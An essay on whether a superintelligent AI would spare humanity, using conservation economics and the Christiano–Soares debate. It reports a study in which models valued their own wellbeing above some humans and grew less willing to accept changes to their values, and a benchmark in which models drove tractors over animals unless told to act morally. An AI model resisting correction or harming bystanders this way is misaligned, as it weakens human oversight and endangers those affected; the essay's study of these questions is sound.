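Yudkowsky makes this point in answer to people who thought a superintelligence would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. He compares the superintelligence with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was then about 170 billion dollars. A Dyson swarm that kept Earth lit would lose a tiny share of its sunlight, and the same share of Arnault's fortune would be 77 dollars. Arnault wouldn't send a stranger 77 dollars just because he could afford it. He could spend that much on a biscuit if he wanted one, but a far poorer person could do the same.

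Billionaires give money away, but they choose the causes. Arnault could afford about 2.2 billion gifts of 77 dollars. There are far more possible uses for 77 dollars than that, so giving at random would be very unlikely to help any particular one. Similarly, a generous AI actor would not protect people unless their survival was among the causes it chose to support.

The comparison is less convincing as a prediction of how a rich actor would treat something unique. Giving 77 dollars to everyone on Earth would cost Arnault more than 600 billion dollars, over three times his fortune, so he has a reason other than indifference to refuse strangers. There is only one Earth, and a billionaire might well pay 77 dollars to save a harmless species from extinction. But for the same reasoning to protect humanity, AI actors would have to see it as a special case too, and they might instead see it as one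 claimant among many, along with other species and older AI systems.

People would also be asking to keep something they already have. Suppose a billionaire took over a small business that earned its owner 77 dollars a year, the owner's only income, and built it into a company worth billions. If the owner asked for a pension of 77 dollars a year, most people would find the request very reasonable because they share ideas about fairness. The billionaire might also worry about courts and newspapers. An AI actor without those ideas or pressures would lose the same amount whether people called the payment a gift or a pension.

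Wealth matters if an AI actor cares slightly about people, because the richer it is, the smaller the share of its wealth it has to give up to protect them. This is why Christiano can hope that very slight kindness would be enough. Yudkowsky's comparison refutes the claim that wealth alone would protect people, but it does not show that AI actors would be indifferent to them, which he argues separately.

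### Wealth shared among copies

An economy can grow enormously without making its members richer. For modest rates of growth:

growth in wealth per head ≈ growth in total wealth − growth in numbers

If a country's wealth grows by 3 percent a year and its population by 1 percent, wealth per head grows by about 2 percent. For most of history, better harvests allowed more children to survive, and the extra people used up most of the gain. Living standards began to rise for good once production grew faster than population, and falling birth rates helped maintain that gap. The people who now pay for reserves have money to spare partly because their grandparents and parents had fewer children.

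AI systems could increase their numbers much faster, because a system can copy itself as soon as it has the hardware to run another copy. If total wealth and the number of copies both double every year, wealth per copy stays the same. Competition could push AI actors in this direction, because somebody would gain by running another copy until a new one earned barely enough to cover its chips and electricity.

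Wealth per copy may not be the right measure, though. A million copies with the same goals could act as one owner and set land aside, as a large company can. Owners of scarce chips or sites might also stay rich while the copies working for them had nothing to spare. Medieval kings kept hunting forests while many of their subjects barely had enough to eat. Rapid copying would be most dangerous for people if the copies had separate interests and competed for the same resources, because each would then have little to spare.

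### How much damage comes before protection

Even actors that will eventually be rich and willing may act too late. India's tigers fell from tens of thousands to fewer than 1,500 before the recent recovery, and more than a century passed between the eradication of wolves from much of Europe and their return. Conservation lag is easier to compare across fast and slow economies when it is measured in doublings of output:

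growth before protection = 2^(lag / doubling time)

| Conservation lag | Time for output to double | Growth before protection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 25 years | 4 times |
| 10 years | 1 year | 1,024 times |
| 2 years | 1 year | 4 times |
| 2 months | 1 month | 4 times |

These figures are only illustrative. An AI economy that began protection after ten years, instead of a human economy's fifty, could still grow about 250 times as much beforehand. To limit that growth to a factor of four, it would have to begin protection within two doublings.

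Damage doesn't have to grow as fast as output, because newer industry may be cleaner. But waste heat is hard to avoid, and a thousandfold rise in energy use would take it to about ten times the rough limit for a livable Earth.

AI actors might notice problems and reach agreements much faster than people do. But if the same abilities also sped up their industry, output might still double at least as many times before protection began. Some delays would be hard to shorten, such as the time it takes for oceans to warm or for a damaged population to show a clear trend. India surveys its tigers every four years, and output that doubled every year would grow sixteenfold between surveys.

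Johnson and colleagues warn that if development is fast and prolonged, carnivores could die out locally before growth slows enough for them to recover. Because some wolves had survived elsewhere, they could return to the parts of Europe that had lost them. If the whole planet became unlivable, no humans would be left to return unless some had already left Earth or survived in shelters. But people can foresee this danger, and protection already in force when rapid growth began would not have to catch up with it.

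## Existence value: caring that something exists

Many people who will never see a wild tiger would give up something to know that wild tigers still exist. Economists call this existence value. It is the closest human counterpart to what people would need from AI actors that had no use for humans.

### Four reasons to keep a crane

The whooping crane is a white bird about five feet tall that breeds in Canada and winters on the Texas coast. People might pay to preserve the species for several reasons.

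| Kind of value | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Use value | A birdwatcher who travels to Texas to see the cranes, or the boat owner who takes her out |
| Option value | Someone with no plans to go who wants to keep the possibility open |
| Bequest value | A grandfather who wants his grandchildren to live in a world with cranes |
| Existence value | Someone who expects nothing from cranes but would be sorry if they died out |

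One person can value the crane in all four ways, and its total economic value is the sum of these values across everyone. Use value is the least reliable protection for an animal, because a profitable use can also destroy a species, as the trade in bison hides nearly did.

According to *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), the US rules on compensation for oil spills define existence value as what people with no plans to use a resource would pay to know that it continues "in a certain state of being". The state matters because someone might pay to know that cranes live in the wild, but not to know that they live in cages.

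The kinds of value are hard to separate. *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* (Richardson and Loomis, 2009) lists a 1983 survey in which households offered about $44 a year (in 2006 prices) to save the whooping crane, while visitors offered $69. The $25 difference may be roughly what seeing the birds is worth, but it could also include existence value, because people who travel to see cranes probably care more than most about whether cranes exist.

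### Krutilla's argument

For a long time, people who wanted to save a species had to claim that it was useful. The ecologist Aldo Leopold recalled that when songbirds seemed to be disappearing early in the twentieth century, ornithologists defended them with "distinctly shaky evidence" that insects would eat people up without the birds. He wrote, in a passage that Banzhaf (2017) quotes, that the evidence had to be economic to count.

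John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, offered a solution in "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967). Most economists remember the paper for its list of reasons to value nature, including the enjoyment of knowing that a unique landscape exists, according to Resources for the Future's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017). Preferring an untouched canyon to cheap electricity is as much an economic preference as any other.

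Krutilla also argued that technology was changing what was scarce. Engineers keep finding substitutes for what land produces, so a country short of timber or dam sites can use other materials and sources of power. But engineers cannot make another Grand Canyon or bring back a lost species. As the supply of products grows and the supply of natural wonders stays the same or shrinks, the wonders become relatively more valuable. He thought the old worry about stocks of natural resources "may now be outmoded by advances in technology", and that the central problem was providing unspoiled nature.

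This can reverse a decision. Suppose a dam in an untouched canyon would earn 10 million dollars in its first year after costs, and the canyon as it stands is worth 5 million a year to people. At a discount rate of 5 percent, if neither figure ever changed, the dam would be worth 200 million dollars in total and the canyon 100 million. Now suppose the dam's advantage over other sources of power shrinks by 2 percent a year, while the canyon's value grows by 2 percent a year:

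dam = 10 / (0.05 + 0.02) ≈ 143 million dollars

canyon = 5 / (0.05 − 0.02) ≈ 167 million dollars

The canyon is now worth more, although the dam would earn twice as much in its first year. Flooding the canyon would also be hard to reverse, while a country that leaves it alone can still build the dam later.

The argument depends on the canyon's starting value. If that had been 1 million dollars a year, the same growth would have brought the total to only 33 million, and the comparison would have favored the dam. Krutilla also left open whose preferences should prevail. In her introduction to a shorter essay he published in 1967, Ann Bartuska asks whether a local person who uses the land should have more say than someone 2,000 miles away who just likes knowing it is there.

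For AI actors, the weak point is the assumption that nobody can remake what is lost. An AI that believed it could recreate people from stored genomes and records would see less reason to keep the originals.

### Asking people what they would pay

The existence of cranes has no market price, so economists ask people what they would pay for it in surveys called contingent valuation. In a well-designed survey, according to *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012), researchers explain a problem and a government plan to deal with it, and make clear that everyone would have to pay through a tax or a bill if the plan went ahead. They then ask each person to say yes or no at a given price, as in a referendum.

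Suppose 60 percent of people say yes at 10 dollars, 40 percent at 50 dollars, 10 percent at 100 dollars, and nobody at 200. Then 20 percent would pay at least 10 dollars but not 50, 30 percent at least 50 but not 100, and 10 percent at least 100. A cautious estimate of the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 100, or 27 dollars.

The best-known use of the method followed the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989. Carson and his colleagues, working for the state, estimated that the American public would pay about 3 billion dollars to avoid another such spill. Other economists put the loss from cancelled recreation at 4 million dollars. Almost all of the value therefore came from people who weren't using the area. The 3 billion dollars amounted to little more than 30 dollars per American household.

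Richardson and Loomis reviewed 31 American studies of threatened and rare species, which contained 67 estimates. Average offers ranged from 8 dollars a year for the striped shiner, a small fish, to 81 dollars for salmon and steelhead trout. (A study of all the migratory fish in parts of Washington State gave far higher figures, but it used a different technique.) In Richardson and Loomis's own example, a 50 percent increase in sea otters is worth about 88 dollars to a household, or 88 million dollars to a million households.

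*The worth of wildlife* (Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2019) collected 109 estimates, from 19 countries, of what households would pay for a species. The average was 414 dollars per household in present value, or about 21 dollars a year at a discount rate of 5 percent.

These figures are probably too high. Pannell (2019), a member of Subroy's team, complains that many surveys asked about "protecting" a species without saying from what, and that the team had to exclude many of them. People also promise more than they pay. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the Desvousges book, Kevin Boyle cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones. The median overestimate was 35 percent.

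Only 36 percent of the households replied to the crane survey, which is another weakness. If the rest cared nothing for cranes, the average would be about 16 dollars, and correcting for the usual overestimate would bring it down to 12. Twelve dollars from each of 100 million households would still be 1.2 billion dollars a year for one species of bird.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

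Economists hired by Exxon raised a more serious objection. Desvousges and colleagues gave 1,205 people in two shopping malls near Atlanta a questionnaire about ducks and other waterfowl that die after landing on ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. They asked what each person would pay for a rule requiring covers on the ponds. Each person saw only one of three figures for the number of deaths the covers would prevent each year: 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

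| Deaths prevented each year | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass "such a simple test". The team had left out 29 percent of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or objected to the question, and the remaining offers varied widely. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true average offer for 200,000 birds could be anywhere from a quarter lower to almost half higher than for 2,000, which is at most a small increase for a hundred times as many birds.

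In a companion experiment, people offered no more for a plan to reduce the damage from all oil spills than for a plan that covered only small ones. The form of the question made a big difference. When the team asked for a yes or no, 34 percent agreed to pay 1,000 dollars, but only 3 percent offered that much when they had to name their own figure.

In 1992 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that people in such surveys are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. That would explain the bird result, since a person can feel just as good about helping 2,000 birds as 200,000.

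Diamond and Hausman (1994), in an earlier article also called *Contingent Valuation*, concluded that current methods were unsuitable for assessing damages or for weighing costs against benefits. They wanted surveys to pass an adding-up test. If people would pay 20 dollars to clean one lake, and another 15 to clean a second lake once the first is clean, they should offer 35 for both. They knew of no survey that had passed. Hausman still called the method "hopeless" in 2012, according to the OECD.

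Defenders of the method do not deny that such results occur, but in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson disputes how general they are. Diamond and Hausman had claimed that few people other than Kahneman and Exxon's researchers had tested separate groups in this way, but Carson counts more than 30 such tests. He also objects to the quality of the critics' surveys and says that a good survey is nothing like stopping people in a shopping mall. His Exxon Valdez questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus maps and photographs.

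Economic theory predicts some of the apparent inconsistencies. A household that would pay 44 dollars a year for cranes will not pay 44,000 for a thousand similar species, because its money is limited and each species partly substitutes for the others. Carson adds that officials who refuse to estimate existence value usually end up treating it as zero, or as unlimited when the law forbids an activity outright. In 1993, an expert panel convened by the US government and chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow cautiously sided with the defenders. It found well-conducted surveys reliable enough to serve as a starting point in court, but required them to show that people offer more when the harm is larger.

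Researchers still struggle to meet that requirement. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their main analysis gave an ambiguous result. Richardson and Loomis's review does not settle it either. In one type of model, doubling the percentage of a population at stake raises offers by more than 80 percent, but in another, a household offers only about $5 more for a 100 percent change than for a 50 percent one.

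Both sides had clients with billions of dollars at stake, so their conclusions deserve some suspicion. The surveys are good evidence that many people place some value on species they never expect to see and that the total is large, but they don't measure the exact amounts reliably.

The bird result may also be weaker evidence about existence value than the critics thought. North America has tens of millions of waterfowl, so even 200,000 deaths a year would not have threatened the survival of a common species. Someone who cared only that ducks continued to exist would have had no reason to offer more to prevent the larger number of deaths.

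### Which species people pay for

Existence value varies greatly between species. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, Metrick and Weitzman (1996) found that "visceral" characteristics, such as a species' size and how far people regard it as a higher form of life, mattered much more in the US government's decisions to protect species and spend money on them than "scientific" ones, such as how endangered a species was and how distinct it was from its relatives. Their earlier working paper, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation* (1994), named the bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear as species that received a lot of attention although they were in relatively little danger.

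Size is another possible reason, besides affection. Large animals need more land, so a bear may cost more to save than a beetle even if officials care equally about both. But American law requires officials to decide which species to list on scientific evidence alone, and Choices, a magazine on agricultural and resource economics, cites research suggesting that a species' appearance and public opinion still affect whether it is listed.

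Surveys of the public support the same conclusion, though less firmly. In two of Richardson and Loomis's models, people offered 115 to 180 percent more for "charismatic" species, mostly large and appealing animals with backbones. But charisma made no detectable difference in a linear model with all their variables. Most of the uncharismatic species in their sample were fish, so they could hardly separate a dislike of uncharismatic species from a dislike of fish. Subroy and colleagues, with newer studies from more countries, also found that people offered significantly more for charismatic species. People offered more for threatened species too. Showing them colour photographs had no significant effect on how much they offered.

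The researchers were also selective about which species they studied. The 67 estimates in Richardson and Loomis's review include eagles, whales, wolves and one shrimp, but no frogs.

Yudkowsky and Soares write on their book's website that people rally to protect pandas, while the gastric-brooding frog languished in obscurity until it died out. China has created dozens of reserves for the giant panda, and in 2016 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved it out of the endangered category. The gastric-brooding frog lived in the rainforests of Queensland, Australia. The mother swallowed her fertilised eggs, stopped producing stomach acid, and weeks later released fully formed young through her mouth. Both of its species had disappeared by the mid-1980s, little more than a decade after biologists described the first.

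The frog should have ranked very high on a scientific scale, because no other known animal raises its young in its stomach. But it was small, brown and slimy, and few people had heard of it. It is an imperfect example of neglect, because the frogs vanished very quickly, perhaps from a disease, and a famous frog might have died out just as fast. Still, the contrast shows that being extraordinary does little to help a species if nobody with the power to protect it finds it appealing.

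### When existence value is enough

A large total value doesn't protect a habitat by itself, because the owner of the land seldom receives any of it. The marsh, for example, would earn its owner 300 dollars a year as a maize field. If a million people each valued its cranes at one cent a year, leaving it alone would be worth 10,000 dollars a year to them. But none of them is likely to pay the owner, since each can enjoy knowing the cranes exist without paying. Resources for the Future's *The Economics of Endangered Species* gives this as a reason why species decline even though people value them. Governments could act on the total, but Australia's NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub, a research programme, found that decisions about threatened species make little use of such estimates.

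Small sums spread over many people are therefore at a disadvantage against large gains for a few, unless a campaign or a law combines them. This helps to explain why most countries have put their reserves on steep, remote land. Existence value is usually enough to protect a place that hardly anyone wants for something else. It sometimes protects places that are more valuable for other uses, as it did when dams were proposed in the Grand Canyon, but it failed to protect Hetch Hetchy.

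AI actors may or may not value the existence of other things in this way. If they did, and were as selective as humans about what they valued, several human traits would affect how well people fared.

Whether AI actors cared that humans exist would probably depend most on how closely humans resembled them. The animals that people call higher forms of life tend to be those most like people. AI actors might likewise favour beings that use language and reason, which would help humans, but they might instead favour beings that think as fast as they do, which would not. If humans could still sabotage industry or build rival AI systems, that danger would count against them, as it does against mosquitoes that carry malaria. Being unique might not help humans any more than it helped the frog.

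An AI actor that cared only about the existence of humanity might care very little how many people there were, and could be as satisfied with 2,000 as with eight billion. Existence value also measures only what something is worth to those who would pay for it. It excludes the crane's own interest in living, and an AI actor that valued people in the same way would leave out what their lives were worth to them.

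## Whether AI actors would value the people who already exist

An AI actor that values humanity's existence is not necessarily kind in Paul Christiano's sense, which requires caring about what weak agents themselves want. A farmer who is kind to a cow in this sense tries to work out what she wants and avoids doing things she would hate, while a farmer who merely likes the look of cows might replace her with a prettier one.

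Christiano made his case in a 2023 online exchange with Nate Soares. He was objecting to people who were nearly certain that AI would kill everyone because it would care nothing about them. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

### The case for a trace of kindness

Christiano reasons from humans, the only powerful minds anyone has observed. He thinks they collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting the wishes of whatever weak agents exist. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated that an AI would gain a billionth of its resources or less by killing people, so an AI with a thousandth of human kindness might spare them.

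He then argues that minds with many mixed preferences probably include some care of this kind. Suppose an AI has *n* separate preferences, and each has an independent chance *q* of being kind. The chance that at least one of them is kind is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If *q*, the chance that any one preference is kind, is one in a thousand, an AI with a thousand independent preferences has a 63 percent chance of having at least one kind preference, and an AI with ten thousand is almost certain to have one. But if all the preferences come from the same source and are kind or unkind together, the chance stays at one in a thousand. The argument therefore depends on how independent an AI's preferences are, which nobody has measured.

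Christiano also thinks such a small amount of care would hardly hurt an AI's ability to compete. If a kind AI grew by one part in a trillion less than its rival in each generation, it would take about 700 billion generations to fall to half the rival's size.

He took Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than people. He thinks nobody knows enough about minds to be that sure of this.

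The claim about humans is probably true, but conservation budgets are poor evidence for it, because most of the money goes to preserving species and not to satisfying the wishes of individual animals. Spending on animal welfare is closer to what Christiano means. A millionth of a $100 trillion world economy is $100 million a year, and animal shelters alone probably cost more than that. But one participant in the debate objected that people spend vastly more on meat, cheese and eggs. A trace of kindness does little for chickens when people have stronger preferences that harm them. Christiano accepts that an AI might have other preferences about people that outweighed its kindness, and his argument covers only AIs that would otherwise be indifferent.

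His point about competition holds only if kindness requires giving up as little early on as in the long run. In an early industrial race, AI systems that refused to pause for people's sake would have more resources for building successors like themselves. An AI could put off being generous until the race was over, but people who had already lost their habitat could not wait that long.

### Learning from a single case

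Humans are only one example of a mind, and people may think kindness is common among minds because humans happen to have it. Critics compare this reasoning to shooting at a barn and then painting a target around the hole.

Christiano agrees that the comparison would work for art, since people's own liking for art might be their only reason to ask whether an AI would like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, even if the species itself was not, so on kindness he treats humans as a fair sample of one.

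A single case can count heavily against an extreme theory. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that half of all minds are kind or that only one in a thousand is. If they meet one mind at random and it is kind, they should be 99.8 percent sure of the first theory. Even if they had initially given that theory only a one-in-a-thousand chance, they should now give it about one in three. The calculation assumes that humans and AI systems come from the same pool of minds. If evolution and machine learning produce very different minds, human kindness is much weaker evidence about AI.

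Yudkowsky thinks AIs and humans are very different. He attributes human kindness to particular circumstances. For example, early humans needed to trade favours but could not keep exact track of kinship or debts, and they understood other people partly by feeling what those people felt. Christiano replies that if many separate factors each add some kindness, other minds probably have their own factors, and the differences tend to average out. He is right if each factor adds kindness on its own. If kindness requires all the factors together, each additional factor makes it rarer, and ten independent conditions that each hold half the time would all hold in only about one mind in a thousand. Neither has shown which description is correct.

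Christiano found one argument for a difference between humans and AI systems compelling. Evolution shaped human motives before humans were clever enough to see when kindness was a waste, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. He agrees that kindness would eventually disappear if this training penalised it for long enough, but he doesn't think ordinary training does so.

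### Which kind of caring

Soares calls the trait "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" brings in too many assumptions. He grants that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way. His main doubt is whether the AI would choose that way.

An AI could satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, but perhaps only the most careful people would survive getting what they wished for. It could also follow what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after much more thought. The choice matters especially for a baby, because satisfying its current preferences might mean never letting it grow up.

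Christiano answered that a helper who saw the creatures dreading the help would normally try something else. Respecting others usually includes letting them run their own affairs. Soares worried less about help that people hated from the start than about a series of changes that they welcomed one by one, but whose end result they would have rejected at the beginning.

This is a serious worry about AI systems that try to improve people's lives, but a weaker objection to the hope of being left alone. An AI can keep the air breathable without a theory of what babies want. Another participant pointed out that the wish not to die is so simple and deep that almost any measure of human preferences would include it. The closest equivalent in conservation to being left alone is a strict reserve, where managers protect the boundary and interfere as little as possible.

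Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guesses that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of fulfilling its own desires. He might pay five dollars to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the money could instead turn the fish into creatures that understood friendship.

The example also shows how an AI could care about people and still not spare them. Suppose it valued leaving people alone at 100 units and replacing them with slightly different beings at 101. It would replace them even if leaving them alone took no resources, because it could not do both on the same planet. The fact that sparing people takes few resources therefore protects them only if the AI has nothing it would rather do with them.

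Oliver Habryka, another participant, questioned whether an AI would keep favouring people who already exist. He thinks that after long reflection he might see no reason to give beings alive today priority over all the others that could live. He compared this to people who stop believing in gods and so stop making sacrifices to them, without feeling that they have become less kind. Ryan Greenblatt replied that even after much reflection, most people would want to keep alive those who did not want to die. Both predictions are untested, because nobody has gone through this kind of reflection.

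The exchange made Soares think it a little more likely that an AI would keep people and warp them (a danger that the bison's cattle genes illustrate) instead of killing them, though he committed himself only to a chance of at least one in a thousand. He and Christiano can both be right, since Christiano's argument is strong against near-certainty that an AI would not care at all, while Soares's is strong against assuming that care of any kind would be enough. If an AI had a 50 percent chance of caring in some way, and one in five of those ways left people alive and free, the chance of a good outcome from kindness would be 10 percent. Those numbers are only an illustration, and neither man had the evidence to estimate them precisely.

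### Preservation as an accident of human psychology

On their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call the wish to preserve nature "another weird contingent drive". Their main objection to the conservation analogy is that an AI would end up with strange and complicated desires of its own, so it would probably never acquire that drive.

The history of conservation supports them on one point, that the wish to conserve depends on circumstances. Americans let hunters destroy the bison herds in the 1870s, and within about forty years other Americans were setting up reserves for the survivors. Human biology had not changed in the meantime, so the change must have come from culture, wealth and seeing what had been lost.

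But if the wish comes largely from culture, AI systems are more likely to acquire it than if it came from a quirk of human genes, because developers train language models on the written record of that culture. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the broader worry about alien drives and concludes that the worry "has real force" but is less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

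### What training adds

Developers train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, most of which people wrote. That text includes much praise for those who save whales and forests, and condemnation of those who wipe species out. Developers then reward the model for being helpful and avoiding harm, and by that point it already represents the idea of treating people well. Evolution had no comparable way to give animals a goal, because it could not start with creatures that already understood the idea of having many descendants.

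But a model can understand an idea without valuing it. The same text contains cruelty, and a model has to predict that too. Yudkowsky compares the results of training to ice cream and condoms. Evolution rewarded a taste for sugar and fat because they kept people alive, and people later invented ice cream, which satisfies the taste without the benefit. An AI that developers rewarded for pleasing people might similarly come to want something that resembles human approval but doesn't require humans. Christiano replies that similar pressures left humans with real kindness, which has lasted in conditions very different from those in which it evolved.

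Training also makes people an unusually prominent subject for an AI, which could be dangerous. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that misaligned AIs might therefore have preferences specifically about humans, and that some of these could lead them to kill people or change them beyond recognition. He thinks this is unlikely to be a large factor. Training thus makes an AI less likely to be completely indifferent to people, but its preferences about them may not be good for them.

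### How current models rank lives

Researchers have begun to measure what language models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of the world and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The team asked in both orders, then fitted a model that gives each outcome a mean utility *μ* and a spread *σ*. The chance of preferring outcome *x* to outcome *y* is:

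P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. When the gap between the means is large compared with the spreads, the model chooses the same outcome almost every time. If a model answered at random, no set of utilities would predict its answers well. The utilities fitted the answers of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1 percent of sampled triples, preferring one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

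To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

They could then calculate how many lives in one country a model valued as highly as one life in another. Suppose *a* is 1 for both countries, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States. One Japanese life then has the same utility as about ten American lives, since ln(10) is about 2.3. They found roughly this rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AI systems above that of certain people.

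The curve itself may matter more for human survival than the differences between countries. On a logarithmic curve, saving 1,000 people instead of one adds as much utility as saving eight billion instead of eight million. If an AI actor's values followed this curve at that scale, it would care much less about the last several billion people than people would want it to. Similarly, people in the survey offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

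Larger models were more averse to outcomes that gave AI coercive power, which is reassuring. But they were also less willing to accept large changes to their own values, which could make bad values harder to correct. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to rescue from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-ranked outcome more than 60 percent of the time.

The rankings depend partly on what a model is doing when researchers ask. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models ranked 50 outcomes in five settings. In one setting, the model was asked directly. In the others, it had to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but three-fifths of the outcomes moved significantly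 in rank between at least two settings. Rankings within the categories of human life, animals and the AI's own preservation were among the least stable, while rankings within the category of world events, such as nuclear war, were the most stable.

Exchange rates varied more across the five settings, with the highest rate 2.47 times the lowest for the median pair of outcomes. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

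Some of the 2.47-fold shift is probably noise, because the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if the underlying preference hasn't changed. A shift of that size would not reverse a ten-to-one preference. But one in ten pairs shifted by a factor of about 20 or more, so a single exchange rate is weak evidence of how a model would value people in another situation.

A model's ranking of outcomes might also have no influence on what it works for. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models then judged the work without seeing which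 outcome the sponsor would fund.

Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, no better than chance. The models could do better work, since they won 76.8 percent when told directly to make an effort. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work for no stated cause. The models seem to have responded more to the ordinary idea of harm than to their own detailed rankings. However, they may not have believed in the sponsor, and writing a better essay differs from giving up land. The experiment shows that a model can state a preference without having it as a goal, though models may still have goals.

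### Animals in the path of a tractor

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to side-effect displacement. Language models direct two tractors harvesting corn, and animals sometimes block the route. Harming them is not part of the task. The model can drive over an animal without penalty or swerve around it, which usually uses two of about 200 units of fuel. No tractor ever ran out of fuel, so sparing the animals required little sacrifice.

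One version of the instructions says that the crew's score depends partly on behaving as moral agents, without defining what is moral. The other version leaves this out. The table gives the share of encounters in which each model drove over the animal.

| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
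| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Nearly all the models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. Terra harvested the most corn in the version that mentioned morality, and killed only three animals in 712 encounters. It clearly could have spared them in the other version too and still harvested well, but it spared none.

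Even with the moral instruction, adding four lines about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3 to 18 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from about 4 to 39 percent. Some models also drove over more animals when swerving used more fuel. Sonnet 5 drove over 17 percent when swerving used one unit of fuel and 38.7 percent when it used eight.

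All nine models in the main test drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models partly spared farm animals as the farmer's property, although the models' messages don't confirm this. If that is right, people who belonged to no AI actor would lack this protection, as the wild animals did. An earlier benchmark found the opposite tendency in models' written answers, which justified harm to farmed animals more readily than harm to wild ones.

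The results don't show that the same models would run over people. Developers put much more effort into teaching models not to harm humans, and this was a simple game whose instructions said that driving over anything except a rock carried no penalty. Some models described it as a game, though this didn't predict which of them spared the animals. Two other models failed the checks, including Claude Opus 5, which gave no answer in about a quarter of encounters because of a content filter. The researchers work mainly for an organisation that wants AI to be more compassionate, so they had an interest in finding a problem. But the scoring was automatic, and the gap between the two versions is too large to be due to chance.

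The test shows that a model can have a concept of morality that includes animals and still not apply it without a reminder. This is a problem for Christiano's hope, because slight care would have to influence the ordinary decisions of an industrial economy, where most instructions would be about output. An AI actor that made its own plans might take people's interests into account more reliably than a model that sees one obstacle at a time, but current measurements can't show whether it would.

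### Reasons to keep people without caring about them

An AI might have selfish reasons to keep people alive. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* gives the example of bees, which people could eradicate but protect because they pollinate crops. That reason would disappear if people had a cheaper way to pollinate.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people would soon stop being useful to AIs. Some writers hope that humans would remain useful as a source of different perspectives, but *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could design minds far more varied than human ones and run them on less energy. A companion page, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, adds that usefulness does not lead to good treatment. Farmers keep chickens for eggs and meat, and have bred some with breasts so large that the birds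 cannot walk. Conditions improved because some people cared about the chickens themselves.

**Scientific interest.** One online essay argues that a superintelligence would want to study human civilisation because it could not learn as much from its own simulations, whose rules it already knew. The superintelligence would leave people alone to avoid spoiling the data, much as space agencies sterilise Mars probes to avoid contaminating the planet.

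An AI that wants to learn about people has the most reason to value them while it cannot yet simulate them accurately. Even then, it may not need many of them. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate most percentages to within about one point, so the other eight billion would add little to that kind of knowledge. An AI might also learn more from experiments than from watching people live as they choose. Scientific interest has only sometimes protected wildlife. William Hornaday wanted a record of the last wild bison, and he could make it with stuffed specimens.

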